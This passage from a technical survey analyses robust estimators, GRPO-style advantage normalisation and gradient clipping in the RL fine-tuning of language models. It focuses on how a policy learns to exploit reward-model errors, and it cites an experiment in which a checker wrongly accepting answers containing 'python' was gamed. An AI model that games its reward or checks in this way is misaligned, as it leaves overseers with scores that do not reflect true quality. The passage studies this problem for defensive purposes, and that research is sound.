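| Catoni | $h = 8.2\sigma$ | $0.12\sigma$ | $h = 6.0\sigma$ | $0.17\sigma$ |

At $\delta$ = 0.1% the trimmed mean has a weaker guarantee than the sample mean, more because the proof is loose than because the estimator is poor. Oliveira and colleagues obtain nearly optimal constants under stronger assumptions. They also cite a comparison on real datasets in which trimming 10% at each end was often among the best methods.

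The right setting depends on $\delta$ in every row except the first. Devroye and colleagues proved that some such dependence is unavoidable, because no single estimator is sub-Gaussian over a useful range of $\delta$ for all distributions with finite variance. Such an estimator does exist if the variance is known to within a constant factor.

Estimating a policy gradient is harder because a gradient is a vector with one entry per policy parameter. Vectors have no natural order, so they have no standard median, and the survey lists five candidates. The trimmed estimator for vectors in Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, has an optimal error bound, but computing it directly takes time exponential in the number of entries.

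### Honest extremes and corrupted samples

The guarantees above assume that every extreme score comes from the distribution whose mean is being estimated, so rare large values contribute to that mean. The estimators limit the influence of these values only because a small sample may contain too many of them, and this limit loosens as the sample grows.

The same tools apply to a different problem, in which an adversary replaces a share $\epsilon$ of the scores with arbitrary values and the statistician wants the mean of the distribution that produced the original scores. Here, no amount of data can remove all of the error. Suppose, as in an example from Lugosi and Mendelson's paper on corrupted data, that a score is 0 with probability $1-\epsilon$, and $+\sigma/\sqrt\epsilon$ or $-\sigma/\sqrt\epsilon$ with probability $\epsilon/2$ each. If the adversary changes every positive score to 0,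 the sample looks exactly like an untouched sample from a distribution without positive scores, whose mean is lower by $\sigma\sqrt\epsilon/2$. An estimator gives the same answer in both cases, so in at least one of them it is wrong by at least half that difference. For $\epsilon$ = 1%, the two means differ by $0.05\sigma$.

Lugosi and Mendelson show that a version of the trimmed mean does about as well as anything can. Its error is at most a constant times

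$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\epsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

More data shrinks only the second term, but lighter tails reduce the first. If the uncorrupted scores are normally distributed, the median's error is only proportional to $\epsilon$ (*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, 2019), and corrupting 1% of a large sample can move the median by about $0.013\sigma$.

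The two problems require very different amounts of trimming. With 100,000 uncorrupted scores and $\delta$ = 0.1%, the rule of Oliveira and colleagues drops 9 scores at each end. If 1% of the scores may be corrupt, it drops 1,009 at each end. Catoni warns against confusing his problem with classical robust statistics for much the same reason. His cut-off depends on the sample size and he estimates the mean itself, whereas classical methods base the cut-off on the amount of contamination and may estimate some other measure of the centre.

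An exploit fits neither problem well. The reward model does assign it its score, so it is a valid sample from the distribution of the proxy reward. One could also treat it as a corrupted measurement of true utility, but the theory then requires an upper limit on the share of exploits, and training tends to raise that share.

### Heavy-tailed bandits

Robust mean estimators work as intended in *bandit* problems. A player faces several slot machines, or arms, each with a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards, and pulls one arm per round. The player's *regret* is the expected reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time. A common strategy, called upper confidence bound (UCB), is to estimate each arm's mean reward, add a margin for uncertainty, and pull the arm with the highest total. Rarely tried arms have wider margins, which makes the player more likely to pull them.

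The usual analysis assumes rewards with tails no heavier than normal ones. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, replaced the sample mean in UCB with a truncated mean, median-of-means or Catoni's estimator, and widened the margin to match each one's guarantee. They found that finite variance is enough for regret of order

$$\sum_i \frac{\log n}{\Delta_i}$$

after $n$ rounds, where $\Delta_i$ is the shortfall of arm $i$'s mean reward from the best arm's. Even bounded rewards would not improve this order in general. If only a moment of order $1+\gamma$ is finite, $1/\Delta_i$ becomes $1/\Delta_i^{1/\gamma}$. For an arm that falls short by 0.1, the factor is 10 when the variance is finite and 100 when $\gamma = 1/2$, and Bubeck and colleagues prove that this deterioration is inevitable.

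Their truncated mean discards any reward whose absolute value exceeds a limit, which rises as rewards accumulate. They object to this estimator because it measures size from zero, so adding the same constant to every reward can change which arm the player pulls. The same objection would apply to Bradley-Terry reward models, whose scores have no natural zero. Median-of-means and Catoni's estimator avoid this problem.

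The method succeeds because the player wants to maximize the mean reward. An arm that gives a reward of 1,000 once in 1,000 pulls and otherwise nothing has a mean reward of 1 per pull. A player who ignored the rare large rewards would wrongly prefer an arm that gives 0.5 every time. It also helps that pulling an arm does not change its rewards.

Later work pursues the same goal in harder settings. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (2022) combines heavy tails with unbounded corruption, uses a Huber estimator, and proves that this problem is strictly harder than the usual bandit problem. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (2025) applies Catoni's estimator when the best arm depends on information the player sees before choosing, much as the best response depends on the prompt.

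### A good estimate of the wrong mean

Now let the arm be a policy and the jackpot an exploit. One response in 1,000 has a proxy reward of 1,000 and a true utility of 0, and every other response has a proxy reward and true utility of 0. The mean proxy reward is 1 and the mean true utility is 0. Any estimate $\hat\mu$ based on the proxy scores satisfies

$$\hat\mu - \mathbb{E}[V] = \big(\hat\mu - \mathbb{E}[U]\big) + \mathbb{E}[X].$$

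Robust estimation reduces the first term on the right. The second term, the average reward error, is 1 here and would still be 1 with a perfect estimator and unlimited data.

With 100 samples in ten blocks, median-of-means almost certainly returns 0. It returns something else only if at least five blocks contain an exploit, which happens about once in 40 million tries. Zero is correct for true utility but is 1 below the mean proxy reward, so the estimation error happens to cancel the reward error. The guarantee allows an error this large because the scores have a standard deviation of 31.6, and with ten samples per block the estimate may be off by as much as 20.

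With 100,000 samples, each block of 10,000 contains about ten exploits and averages about 1. Median-of-means therefore returns the corrupted mean, about 1. Its error bound has shrunk to 0.63, so an estimate of 0 would now violate the bound.

The other estimators behave similarly. The table shows what each one typically returns when the sample contains the expected number of exploits, rounded down. The growing threshold follows Zhou and colleagues' rule with $\delta$ = 0.1%.

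| Samples | Exploits | Median-of-means, ten blocks | Trimmed mean, 9 dropped at each end | Huber, $\tau$ growing as $\sqrt n$ | Huber, $\tau = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 100 | about 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.01 |

An estimator is *consistent* if it approaches the true mean as the sample grows. This is usually desirable, but here it means that the protection lasts only while the sample is small. By 10,000 samples, the growing Huber threshold has passed 1,000 and no longer has any effect. Lasting protection requires a fixed threshold, as in the last column, which deliberately biases the estimate and also shrinks the contribution of legitimate high scores. A fixed threshold still protects only while exploits are a minority. When they pass half of the sample, the estimate with $\tau =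 10$ jumps from about 10 to about 990.

The objection does not apply when the errors average to zero ($\mathbb{E}[X] = 0$), because the mean proxy reward then equals the mean true utility, and robust estimators help just as they do in bandit problems. But a mean error of zero under the base policy may not stay zero, because training favours responses with positive errors.

### Few samples per prompt

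The best reply to the objection is that fine-tuning never collects 100,000 responses to one prompt from one version of the policy. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 per question, and the policy changes with every update. A group of 64 has a 6% chance of containing the exploit in the example, and when it does, the exploit need not affect a robust estimate for that group.

This protection remains when the estimates from many groups are averaged. Median-of-means with ten blocks, run separately on 1,000 groups of 100 responses, returns 0 for practically every group, so the average of the 1,000 estimates is also 0, whereas a single median-of-means over all 100,000 responses gives about 1. Keeping the groups small and separate has much the same effect as fixing the threshold and introduces the same kind of lasting bias.

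The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it gives up most of the theory.

The trimmed-mean theorem gives no guarantee for groups of fewer than 28 responses. For 64 responses in 32 blocks of two, median-of-means guarantees only that the error is below $1.4\sigma$ with 98% probability. These estimators protect the policy in such small groups because they tend to give a typical score instead of the average, a bias that the theory is meant to remove.

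Each prompt also needs its own estimate. If the same exploit works on every prompt, a batch of 1,000 prompts with 64 responses each contains about 64 exploits, and a ten-block median-of-means over the whole batch again returns about 1. Even with separate estimates, a robust average can serve only as the baseline in the advantage, so the exploit's own reward is still 1,000.

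## Robust baselines and bounded advantages within a group of responses

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a reward of 1,000 never becomes an advantage of 1,000. An extreme reward inflates the standard deviation, which limits how much a response that exploits the reward model can change the policy. The same inflation shrinks the differences among the other responses' advantages almost to nothing. Robust baselines and bounded advantages are meant to preserve those differences, but they do much less about the reward that the exploit earns.

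### What one extreme reward does to its group

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, analyse a group of $G$ rewards in which one reward, $U_j$, grows by $\Delta$ while the others stay fixed. If the original mean is $\bar U$ and the original variance is $s^2$, the mean rises by $\Delta/G$ and the variance becomes

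$$s_\Delta^2 = s^2 + \frac{2\Delta\,(U_j - \bar U)}{G} + \frac{G-1}{G^2}\,\Delta^2.$$

For large $\Delta$ the last term dominates, and the standard deviation is about $\Delta\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The outlier lies about $\Delta(G-1)/G$ above the new mean and every other response about $\Delta/G$ below it. After the division, the advantages approach

$$A_j \to \sqrt{G-1}, \qquad A_i \to -\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}} \quad \text{for every other response } i.$$

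The first limit is also an upper bound on every advantage. GRPO advantages sum to zero, and their squares sum to at most $G$. If one advantage is $a$, the others sum to $-a$, so their squares sum to at least $a^2/(G-1)$. Adding $a^2$ gives at least $a^2G/(G-1)$ for the whole group, and since this can't exceed $G$, $a \le \sqrt{G-1}$.

With eight responses, the limits are 2.65 for the outlier and −0.38 for each of the others. Suppose seven honest responses have scores equal to their true utilities of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the eighth is an exploit with a true utility of 0.

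| Exploit's score | Exploit's advantage | Best honest response | Worst honest response | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00 | +1.60 | −1.60 | 3.21 |
| 10 | 1.93 | +0.83 | −1.38 | 2.20 |
| 20 | 2.49 | +0.18 | −0.89 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 2.64 | −0.28 | −0.47 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | −0.37 | −0.39 | 0.02 |

Raising the exploit's score from 100 to 1,000 barely changes its advantage, so GRPO already limits the effect of an extreme reward. But training still pushes the policy towards the exploit more strongly than towards any other response. Once the exploit scores more than 28, even the best honest answer has a negative advantage, as in the earlier four-response example. At 1,000, the policy learns almost nothing about which honest answers are better.

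The cap depends on the group size. It is 7.9 for the groups of 64 in DeepSeekMath and 1 for a group of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. An exploit that beats an honest response by 997 points then has the same effect as one that beats it by one point.

Some developers use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation and so removes the cap. In the last row of the table, the exploit's advantage would be 871.5 and the honest ones would range from −121.5 to −127.5. The six-point gap between the best and worst honest answers would remain, but it would have little effect compared with the exploit's advantage.

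### Why a robust baseline is not enough

A second proposition by Li and colleagues shows that replacing the mean with the median, which is 4.5 in the last row of the table, cannot solve the problem by itself. Suppose the baseline stays bounded as the outlier grows, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the baseline, divided by a scale common to all responses. If the scale also stays bounded, the outlier's advantage grows without limit. Keeping that advantage bounded requires the scale to grow in proportion to the outlier, which sends all the other responses' advantages to zero.

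The table applies four methods to the group in which the exploit scores 1,000. The third divides by the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance of the scores from their median, which is 2 in this group.

| Baseline and scale | Exploit | Best honest response | Worst honest response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, standard deviation (GRPO) | 2.65 | −0.37 | −0.39 | 0.02 |
| Median, root-mean-square distance from it | 2.83 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
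| Median, median absolute deviation | 498 | +1.25 | −1.75 | 3.00 |
| Median, bounded distances ($\kappa = 3$, explained below) | 1.68 | +1.07 | −1.27 | 2.34 |

The second method improves on GRPO by preventing the exploit from lowering the advantages of all the honest responses. However, it erases the differences among those responses just as thoroughly and gives the exploit slightly more weight, because the limit of the outlier's advantage is now $\sqrt{G}$. The third method preserves the differences but gives the exploit an enormous advantage, which PPO's clipped ratio would not limit.

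An earlier method by several of the same researchers changed only the baseline. In *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) split the rewards into blocks, computed a robust centre for each block and used the median of these centres as the baseline, but kept the ordinary standard deviation. They trained pairs of models that criticise each other's answers, and added noise from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

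The results were mixed. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 13 of the 40 problems in AMC23, a mathematics competition, with the robust baseline and 9 with GRPO. In one comparison using a 7-billion-parameter model, both methods had the same accuracy on the 500-problem MATH500 benchmark, but the model solved 3 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems with the robust baseline and 5 with GRPO. The noise was also random, so a policy could not learn to produce responses that get extra reward from it, as it can when a reward model has an exploitable error.

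### Bounding each response's distance from the baseline

The newer method, RoVR-GSPO, changes both the baseline and the distances from it. (GSPO is similar to GRPO but uses one probability ratio for a whole response instead of one for each token.) RoVR-GSPO first computes a robust reference $\hat\theta$ for the group. As in median-of-means, it divides the rewards into blocks, but it replaces each block's average with a centre much like the Huber estimator. It then takes the median of the centres and applies a correction to reduce the variance.

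Next, it passes each response's distance from the reference, $u = U_i - \hat\theta$, through the function

$$\chi_\kappa(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1 + (u/\kappa)^2}}.$$

For small $u$ the function is almost equal to $u$, with a difference of at most $|u|^3/2\kappa^2$. For large $u$ it levels off at $\kappa$. The advantage is the mapped distance divided by the root mean square of all the mapped distances in the group:

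$$A_i = \frac{\chi_\kappa(U_i - \hat\theta)}{\sqrt{s_{\min}^2 + \frac{1}{G}\sum_j \chi_\kappa(U_j - \hat\theta)^2}},$$

where $s_{\min}$ is a small constant like the one in GRPO's denominator. A single outlier can add at most $\kappa^2/G$ to the expression under the root, however large its reward, so it can no longer inflate the scale without limit. The last row of the table uses $\kappa = 3$ and, for simplicity, the median as the reference. The best honest response has a clearly positive advantage and the worst a clearly negative one.

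The exploit still has the highest advantage in the group, at 1.68. No choice of $\kappa$ can change its rank, because $\chi_\kappa$ always increases with $u$, so the response with the highest reward always has the highest advantage. A very small $\kappa$ would give all responses above the reference nearly the same advantage, but at best this puts the exploit level with the good answers.

The accuracy of a block-based reference also depends on how outliers are spread over the blocks. In one simulation, Li and colleagues divided 128 values into eight blocks and shifted 16 of the values upwards by 8. When they spread the shifted values evenly over the blocks, median-of-means had a typical error of 1.0, no better than the plain mean, because every block average was too high. The RoVR reference had an error of 0.27. When all the shifted values were in one block, median-of-means and RoVR both had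 an error of about 0.12.

This protection is limited in small groups. The method needs at least three blocks of three, or nine responses, to withstand one completely corrupted block and one bad score in each of the others. Like the median, it fails once half the responses in the group are exploits.

### How RoVR-GSPO performed

Li and colleagues tested the normalisation separately from training on 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored by the InternLM2 reward model. They shifted one reward at a time, up or down, by as much as 16 standard deviations of the whole set of scores. That is more than 110 times the typical standard deviation within a group. The table gives the median results for the largest shift. An ideal method would score 1 in both columns.

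| Method | Growth in the scale | Share of the contrast among clean responses retained |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO normalisation | 27.4 times | 0.036 |
| Robust reference only | 28.2 times | 0.035 |
| Robust reference and bounded distances | 1.9 times | 0.520 |

The robust reference moved by only 0.06 standard deviations, whereas the mean moved by a full standard deviation. Yet by itself the robust reference preserved no more contrast than GRPO, as the second proposition predicts. Bounding the distances preserved about half of the contrast, and nearly as much for a shift of four standard deviations (0.529, against 0.145 for GRPO).

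The outlier itself lost little influence. With the test's $\kappa = 1$ and a typical within-group standard deviation of 0.165, an upward outlier's advantage falls only from about 3.9 to about 3.4. If the other scores were roughly normal, setting $\kappa$ to 0.165 would reduce the advantage to about 1.6 but would also compress the larger differences among honest responses. The appropriate $\kappa$ therefore depends on how widely honest scores vary within a group, which can differ between prompts.

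The training experiments compared RoVR-GSPO with GSPO on five mathematics benchmarks, using two models and two kinds of reward. RoVR-GSPO had the higher average over three runs in all 20 comparisons. With the InternLM2 reward model, average accuracy rose by 3.97 points for the Qwen model and 1.96 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. With a rule-based answer checker, it rose by 2.08 and 1.27 points, respectively.

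These gains are only weak evidence for robust rewards, because RoVR-GSPO also uses a robust average of the token probability ratios, which is unrelated to reward errors. Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately on the Qwen model with the InternLM2 reward.

| Version | Average gain over GSPO (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Robust rewards only | 1.00 |
| Robust probability ratios only | 2.20 |
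| Both | 3.97 |

Two-thirds of the 1.00-point gain comes from AIME 2025, where the increase amounts to one more correct answer out of 30. Accuracy fell slightly on another benchmark, Minerva Math. Controlling extreme scores also can't explain the improvement with the rule-based checker, because a checker with bounded rewards doesn't produce extreme scores.

The benchmarks do not measure exploitation either, because nobody planted an exploit or counted how often the trained policies used one, and the contamination test altered saved scores without retraining the policy. The paper's ethics statement says that robust aggregation reduces sensitivity to isolated scoring errors but does not make the reward model valid, and it recommends independent audits of the reward.

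### Median baselines in small groups

The mean is also unreliable in small groups, even without any exploit, because it is computed from few samples. Kim (2026) argues in *MC-GRPO* that this can reverse the direction of an update. In Kim's example, a response with a reward of 0.5 has a positive advantage in a group of eight but a negative one in a group of four, where a single high reward has more effect on the mean.

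Kim measured these *sign flips* by drawing 128 responses to each of 250 prompts and treating the sign of each response's advantage in the full set as correct. Kim then checked how often the sign differed when the advantage was computed within a random subset of two, four or eight responses. Flips were most common in groups of two and four, and a median baseline reduced them in all three combinations of model and dataset. In a separate experiment, Kim reversed randomly chosen signs during training. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of reversed signs grew, and reversing 5% of them lowered it by about four percentage points.

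MC-GRPO therefore uses the median as its baseline and the median absolute deviation as its scale. It draws one extra response to make the group size odd, so that one response is the median and has zero advantage. The method leaves this response out of the update, which keeps the number of training samples the same as in ordinary GRPO.

| Model and benchmark | Training responses per prompt | GRPO | MC-GRPO |
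|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 2 | 78.92% | 83.54% |
| | 4 | 81.34% | 84.01% |
| | 8 | 84.53% | 84.60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 2 | 72.2% | 76.8% |
| | 4 | 74.4% | 76.6% |
| | 8 | 75.8% | 77.0% |

Training took about 7% longer for Qwen3-1.7B with four responses. To check whether the extra response explained the gains, Kim also gave GRPO an extra response and discarded the one with the smallest advantage. This version reached only 79.68% with two training responses, and it did worse than ordinary GRPO with four or eight. The two-response comparison is a little uncertain because the paper lists the same 83.54% result once with three sampled responses and once with four.

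Fewer sign flips may not explain all of the improvement. If a reward can take only two values, the mean lies between them, so a correct answer cannot have a negative advantage or a wrong answer a positive one. Such a reversal requires at least three values. Kim's reward for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has three: 2 for an exact match, 1.5 for an equal number in a different form, and 0 otherwise. On MATH-500 the accuracy reward is normally 2 or 0, so any reversals there must come from other reward terms, such as one for formatting.

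Ties can also make the median absolute deviation zero. If four of five responses score 2 and one scores 0, only the small constant in the denominator keeps the lowest response's advantage finite, and with a constant of 0.0001 that advantage is −20,000. The training runs still went well, perhaps because the AdamW optimiser rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients. With 0-or-1 rewards, a median baseline gives zero advantage to every response with the more common reward. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) shows that quantile baselines in general give zero advantage to either all the correct responses or all the incorrect ones.

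MC-GRPO addresses a badly estimated average but does not limit the advantage given to an extreme score. An exploit scoring 1,000 would receive an advantage of several hundred, as in the third method above. The experiments could not show this weakness because their mathematics rewards have no extreme scores. Kim tested only rewards from automatic checks and says it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to the noisier scores of learned reward models.

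### Correcting 0-or-1 rewards for known error rates

Since no function of the rewards can single out a false pass, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use estimates of how often the check makes mistakes. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that a wrong response passes and $\rho^-$ the probability that a correct one fails. If $V$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the average observed reward is

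$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid V] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,V.$$

Solving for $V$ gives the corrected reward

$$\hat U = \frac{U - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}.$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.2$ and $\rho^- = 0.1$, a pass counts as 1.14 and a fail as −0.29. The corrected reward then averages exactly 1 for a correct response, which passes 90% of the time, and 0 for a wrong one, which passes 20% of the time. The correction requires $\rho^+ + \rho^- < 1$, so that passing remains evidence of being correct.

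Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction. The correction subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, and GRPO undoes both steps when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the advantages don't change. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either skip the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, or divide by an estimate of what it would be without errors.

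To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and corrupted half of the correct answers by changing numbers in math answers or adding bugs to code. They then counted the reward model's mistakes. For AceMath-7B-RM, with its scores converted to pass or fail, the estimates were 2.0% for $\rho^+$ and 39.2% for $\rho^-$. A reward model for code accepted 53% of the wrong programs.

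With AceMath as the reward and no division by the standard deviation, the correction raised GSM8K accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and from 70.9% to 73.2% for a smaller Qwen model. On code, accuracy rose from 8.55% to 8.68% for Llama and from 9.0% to 10.5% for Qwen.

One comparison suggests that chance could account for some of these differences. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the corrected reward with ordinary normalisation, which by their argument should be equivalent to no correction. With one reward model, accuracy was 72.8% with this version and 76.5% without correction. This 3.7-point difference between practically identical methods is larger than several of the reported gains.

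In the Dr. GRPO version, the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/(1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)$, because the experiments used a single pair of error rates for all prompts. This factor is 1.7 for AceMath, and a developer could get the same effect by giving the reward 1.7 times as much weight relative to the KL penalty. The scaling compensates for the weaker learning signal that random errors cause, but in the earlier group of eight programs, where two correct programs and one exploit pass, all three still receive the same advantage.

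The method also assumes that errors are random given whether a response is correct. A wrong answer key violates this assumption because it affects every response to a question in the same way. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested a related correction on mathematics problems where half of the answer keys were a model's own wrong answers. The corrected method did about as well as plain GRPO, and both scored more than three percentage points lower on MATH-500 than training on clean data did.

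Exploits violate the assumption more seriously. AceMath's 2% false-pass rate is an average over answers with altered numbers, but if a policy finds one kind of wrong answer that always passes, the rate for that kind of answer is 100%. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false passes that a policy can learn to trigger. They describe a controlled arithmetic experiment in which accuracy fell to 0.6% when the check wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% under a clean check.

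## Bounded-influence gradients and the growth of an exploit during training

How far a response moves the policy depends on the product of its advantage, the likelihood ratio and the gradient of the log-probability. Developers use the word "clipping" for methods that limit different parts of this product. Some of these methods limit how much a single overscored response can change the policy in one update. The theory behind them usually assumes a fixed share of bad samples, but training can make an exploit more common with every update.

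### What each kind of clipping limits

For a single token, the gradient of the PPO or GRPO objective is

$$g = \mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}} \cdot A \cdot \rho \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

a decomposition that Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, use to study each part separately. Here $A$ is the advantage and $\rho$ is PPO's probability ratio. The first factor is 0 if PPO's clip has switched the token off and 1 otherwise.

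The last factor is the least likely to become very large, because its length is at most $\sqrt 2$ when measured at the network's output scores for the next token. The other two factors have no upper limit. The layers below the output can still enlarge the last factor.

*PPO ratio clipping* limits $\rho$ on only one side, which depends on the sign of the advantage. It removes a token from the gradient if the advantage is positive and the ratio has risen above $1+\varepsilon$, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio has fallen below $1-\varepsilon$. As Li and colleagues point out, a token with a negative advantage stays in when its ratio rises, so a ratio of 20 multiplies its contribution by 20. *When to Stop Reusing* (2026) notes that the old policy of a language model gives many tokens tiny probabilities, and dividing by them can inflate the ratio by orders of magnitude when training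 reuses samples. According to *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), clipping also tends to remove low-probability tokens more often than others, which can rotate the gradient even when its length stays the same.

Ratio clipping does little against an overscored response, because it has no effect at the first step after sampling. It can stop later steps on the same batch from raising the response's probability further, but it doesn't undo the first step.

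*Advantage clipping* replaces $A$ with the nearest value between $-c$ and $c$. The bounded distances in RoVR-GSPO do much the same thing more smoothly.

*Batch gradient-norm clipping* averages the gradients of all the responses and shortens the average if it is longer than $c$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1.0 as the typical value of $c$, with the norm computed over all the network's parameters. It warns that without clipping, one bad batch can produce a gradient 100 times the normal length and ruin the model in a single step.

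*Per-sample clipping* applies the same rule to each response before averaging:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N g_i \,\min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\|g_i\|}\right).$$

One response can then contribute at most $c/N$, whatever its score, ratio or log-probability gradient. This is bounded influence in the strict sense.

Suppose a batch has seven honest responses, whose gradients all have length 1 and point in the same direction, and one exploit, whose gradient has length 100 and is perpendicular to the others. The table uses $c = 1$ for both methods.

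| Method | Movement in the honest direction | Movement in the exploit's direction | Exploit relative to honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.875 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| Batch clipping | 0.070 | 0.998 | 14.3 |
| Per-sample clipping | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.14 |

Batch clipping makes the step more than twelve times shorter, but the exploit still outweighs the honest responses by 14 to 1, so the policy learns almost nothing from them. The shorter step still helps by preventing a destructive jump. Adam-family optimisers weaken this benefit when large gradients persist, because they divide each step by the recent size of the gradients.

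Per-sample clipping leaves the gradients of the other responses unchanged and limits a single exploit among eight responses to one eighth of the update. It requires a lot of extra computation because ordinary training computes only the average gradient, not the individual ones. It also doesn't limit the number of exploits that contribute, so if half of the responses are exploits, they contribute half of the update.

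### Heavy-tailed gradients in PPO

Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) made the best-known attempt to bring robust gradient estimation into PPO. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, they measured the kurtosis of the gradient lengths on eight control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Kurtosis is a statistic based on fourth powers that increases with extreme values. High kurtosis in a finite sample suggests a heavy tail but doesn't establish one.

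At the first step after sampling, the gradients became more heavy-tailed as training progressed. The trend disappeared when the researchers divided each gradient by its advantage, so extreme advantages were the source. At later steps on the same data, the likelihood ratios made the tails heavier still. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with normally distributed actions. If the new policy's standard deviation $\sigma_1$ is larger than the old policy's $\sigma_2$, the ratio has a power-law tail with exponent

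$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2}.$$

Raising the standard deviation by 10% gives an exponent of 5.8. Raising it by about 41% lowers the exponent to 2, where the variance of the ratio is infinite.

PPO's clipping offset the extreme ratios but not the extreme advantages. Also clipping negative advantages, with a threshold tuned for each task, improved performance on five of the eight tasks.

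They then removed three of PPO's clips (on the likelihood ratio, the value network's loss and the gradient norm) and used a *geometric median-of-means* instead. This version of median-of-means for vectors returns the point with the smallest total distance to the blocks' average gradients. For $n$ samples with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, its error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{trace}(\Sigma)\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

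with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of blocks depends only on $\delta$ and is 25 for $\delta$ = 0.1%. Training therefore needs 25 gradients per step and not one for every sample. On seven tasks, the method did significantly better than PPO without clips and came close to PPO with all of them, but it did not beat the full version.

This was a success against estimation noise. In these tasks the simulator's reward is the true objective, so there is no reward error to exploit. The extreme advantages were also mostly negative, and positive advantages stayed light-tailed, whereas an overscored response has a large positive advantage every time it is sampled.

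Garg and colleagues concluded that PPO's clips help mainly by offsetting heavy tails. Newer experiments suggest that this explanation is incomplete for language models. Zhang, Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a task where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With two updates per batch, GRPO remained stable when they dropped the ratio $\rho$ from the gradient and kept the clip, but became unstable when they kept $\rho$ and dropped the clip. A related method with neither $\rho$ nor the clip collapsed unless they added a strong enough KL penalty. So besides the removal of extreme ratios, training needed some limit on how far the policy moved.

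With only one update per batch, the clip never takes effect, and GRPO collapsed after some initial improvement. Zhang and colleagues propose ignoring any response whose tokens have an average log-probability above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability above about 86%. Training remained stable with this rule. The rule would stop reinforcing an exploit that the policy already produces with near certainty, but it would also stop reinforcing equally likely correct answers.

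### Guarantees for a fixed share of corruption

A second project from 2021, *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues), dealt directly with false rewards. In its setting, an adversary knows the learning algorithm and watches every step. In at most a share $\epsilon$ of the episodes, the adversary can replace the reward and the next state with any values. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, which for a language model would be one response.

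No algorithm can fully overcome this adversary. For every algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, it fails to find a policy within

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

of the best one, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the highest possible total is $1/(1-\gamma)$, and 1% corruption can cost half a percent of it even with unlimited data. The proof uses two environments in which no single policy does well, and an adversary who makes one look like the other.

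The positive results assume that the expected total reward after an action is a linear function of known features, that the number of actions is small, and that the uncorrupted rewards have finite variance. They also assume that training can start from states that cover those the best policy would visit. The results concern the *natural policy gradient*, a variant of the policy gradient that corrects for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities.

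| Result | Distance from the best policy | Power of $\epsilon$ at 1% corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any algorithm | order $\epsilon$ | 0.01 |
| Ordinary natural policy gradient, corrupted rewards between 0 and 1 | order $\sqrt\epsilon$ | 0.10 |
| Filtered policy gradient, unlimited corrupted rewards | order $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 |

The last column leaves out constants, which can be large. When the guaranteed loss scales with the fourth root of the corruption, halving it requires a sixteenfold reduction in corruption. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could match the lower bound.

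The *filtered policy gradient* uses SEVER, an existing method, to remove suspicious samples. The natural policy gradient fits a linear regression to the observed rewards at each iteration. After each fit, SEVER computes the gradient of every sample's squared error and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. If the variation is too large, it deletes the samples whose gradients lie beyond a randomly chosen cut-off along that direction and refits the regression.

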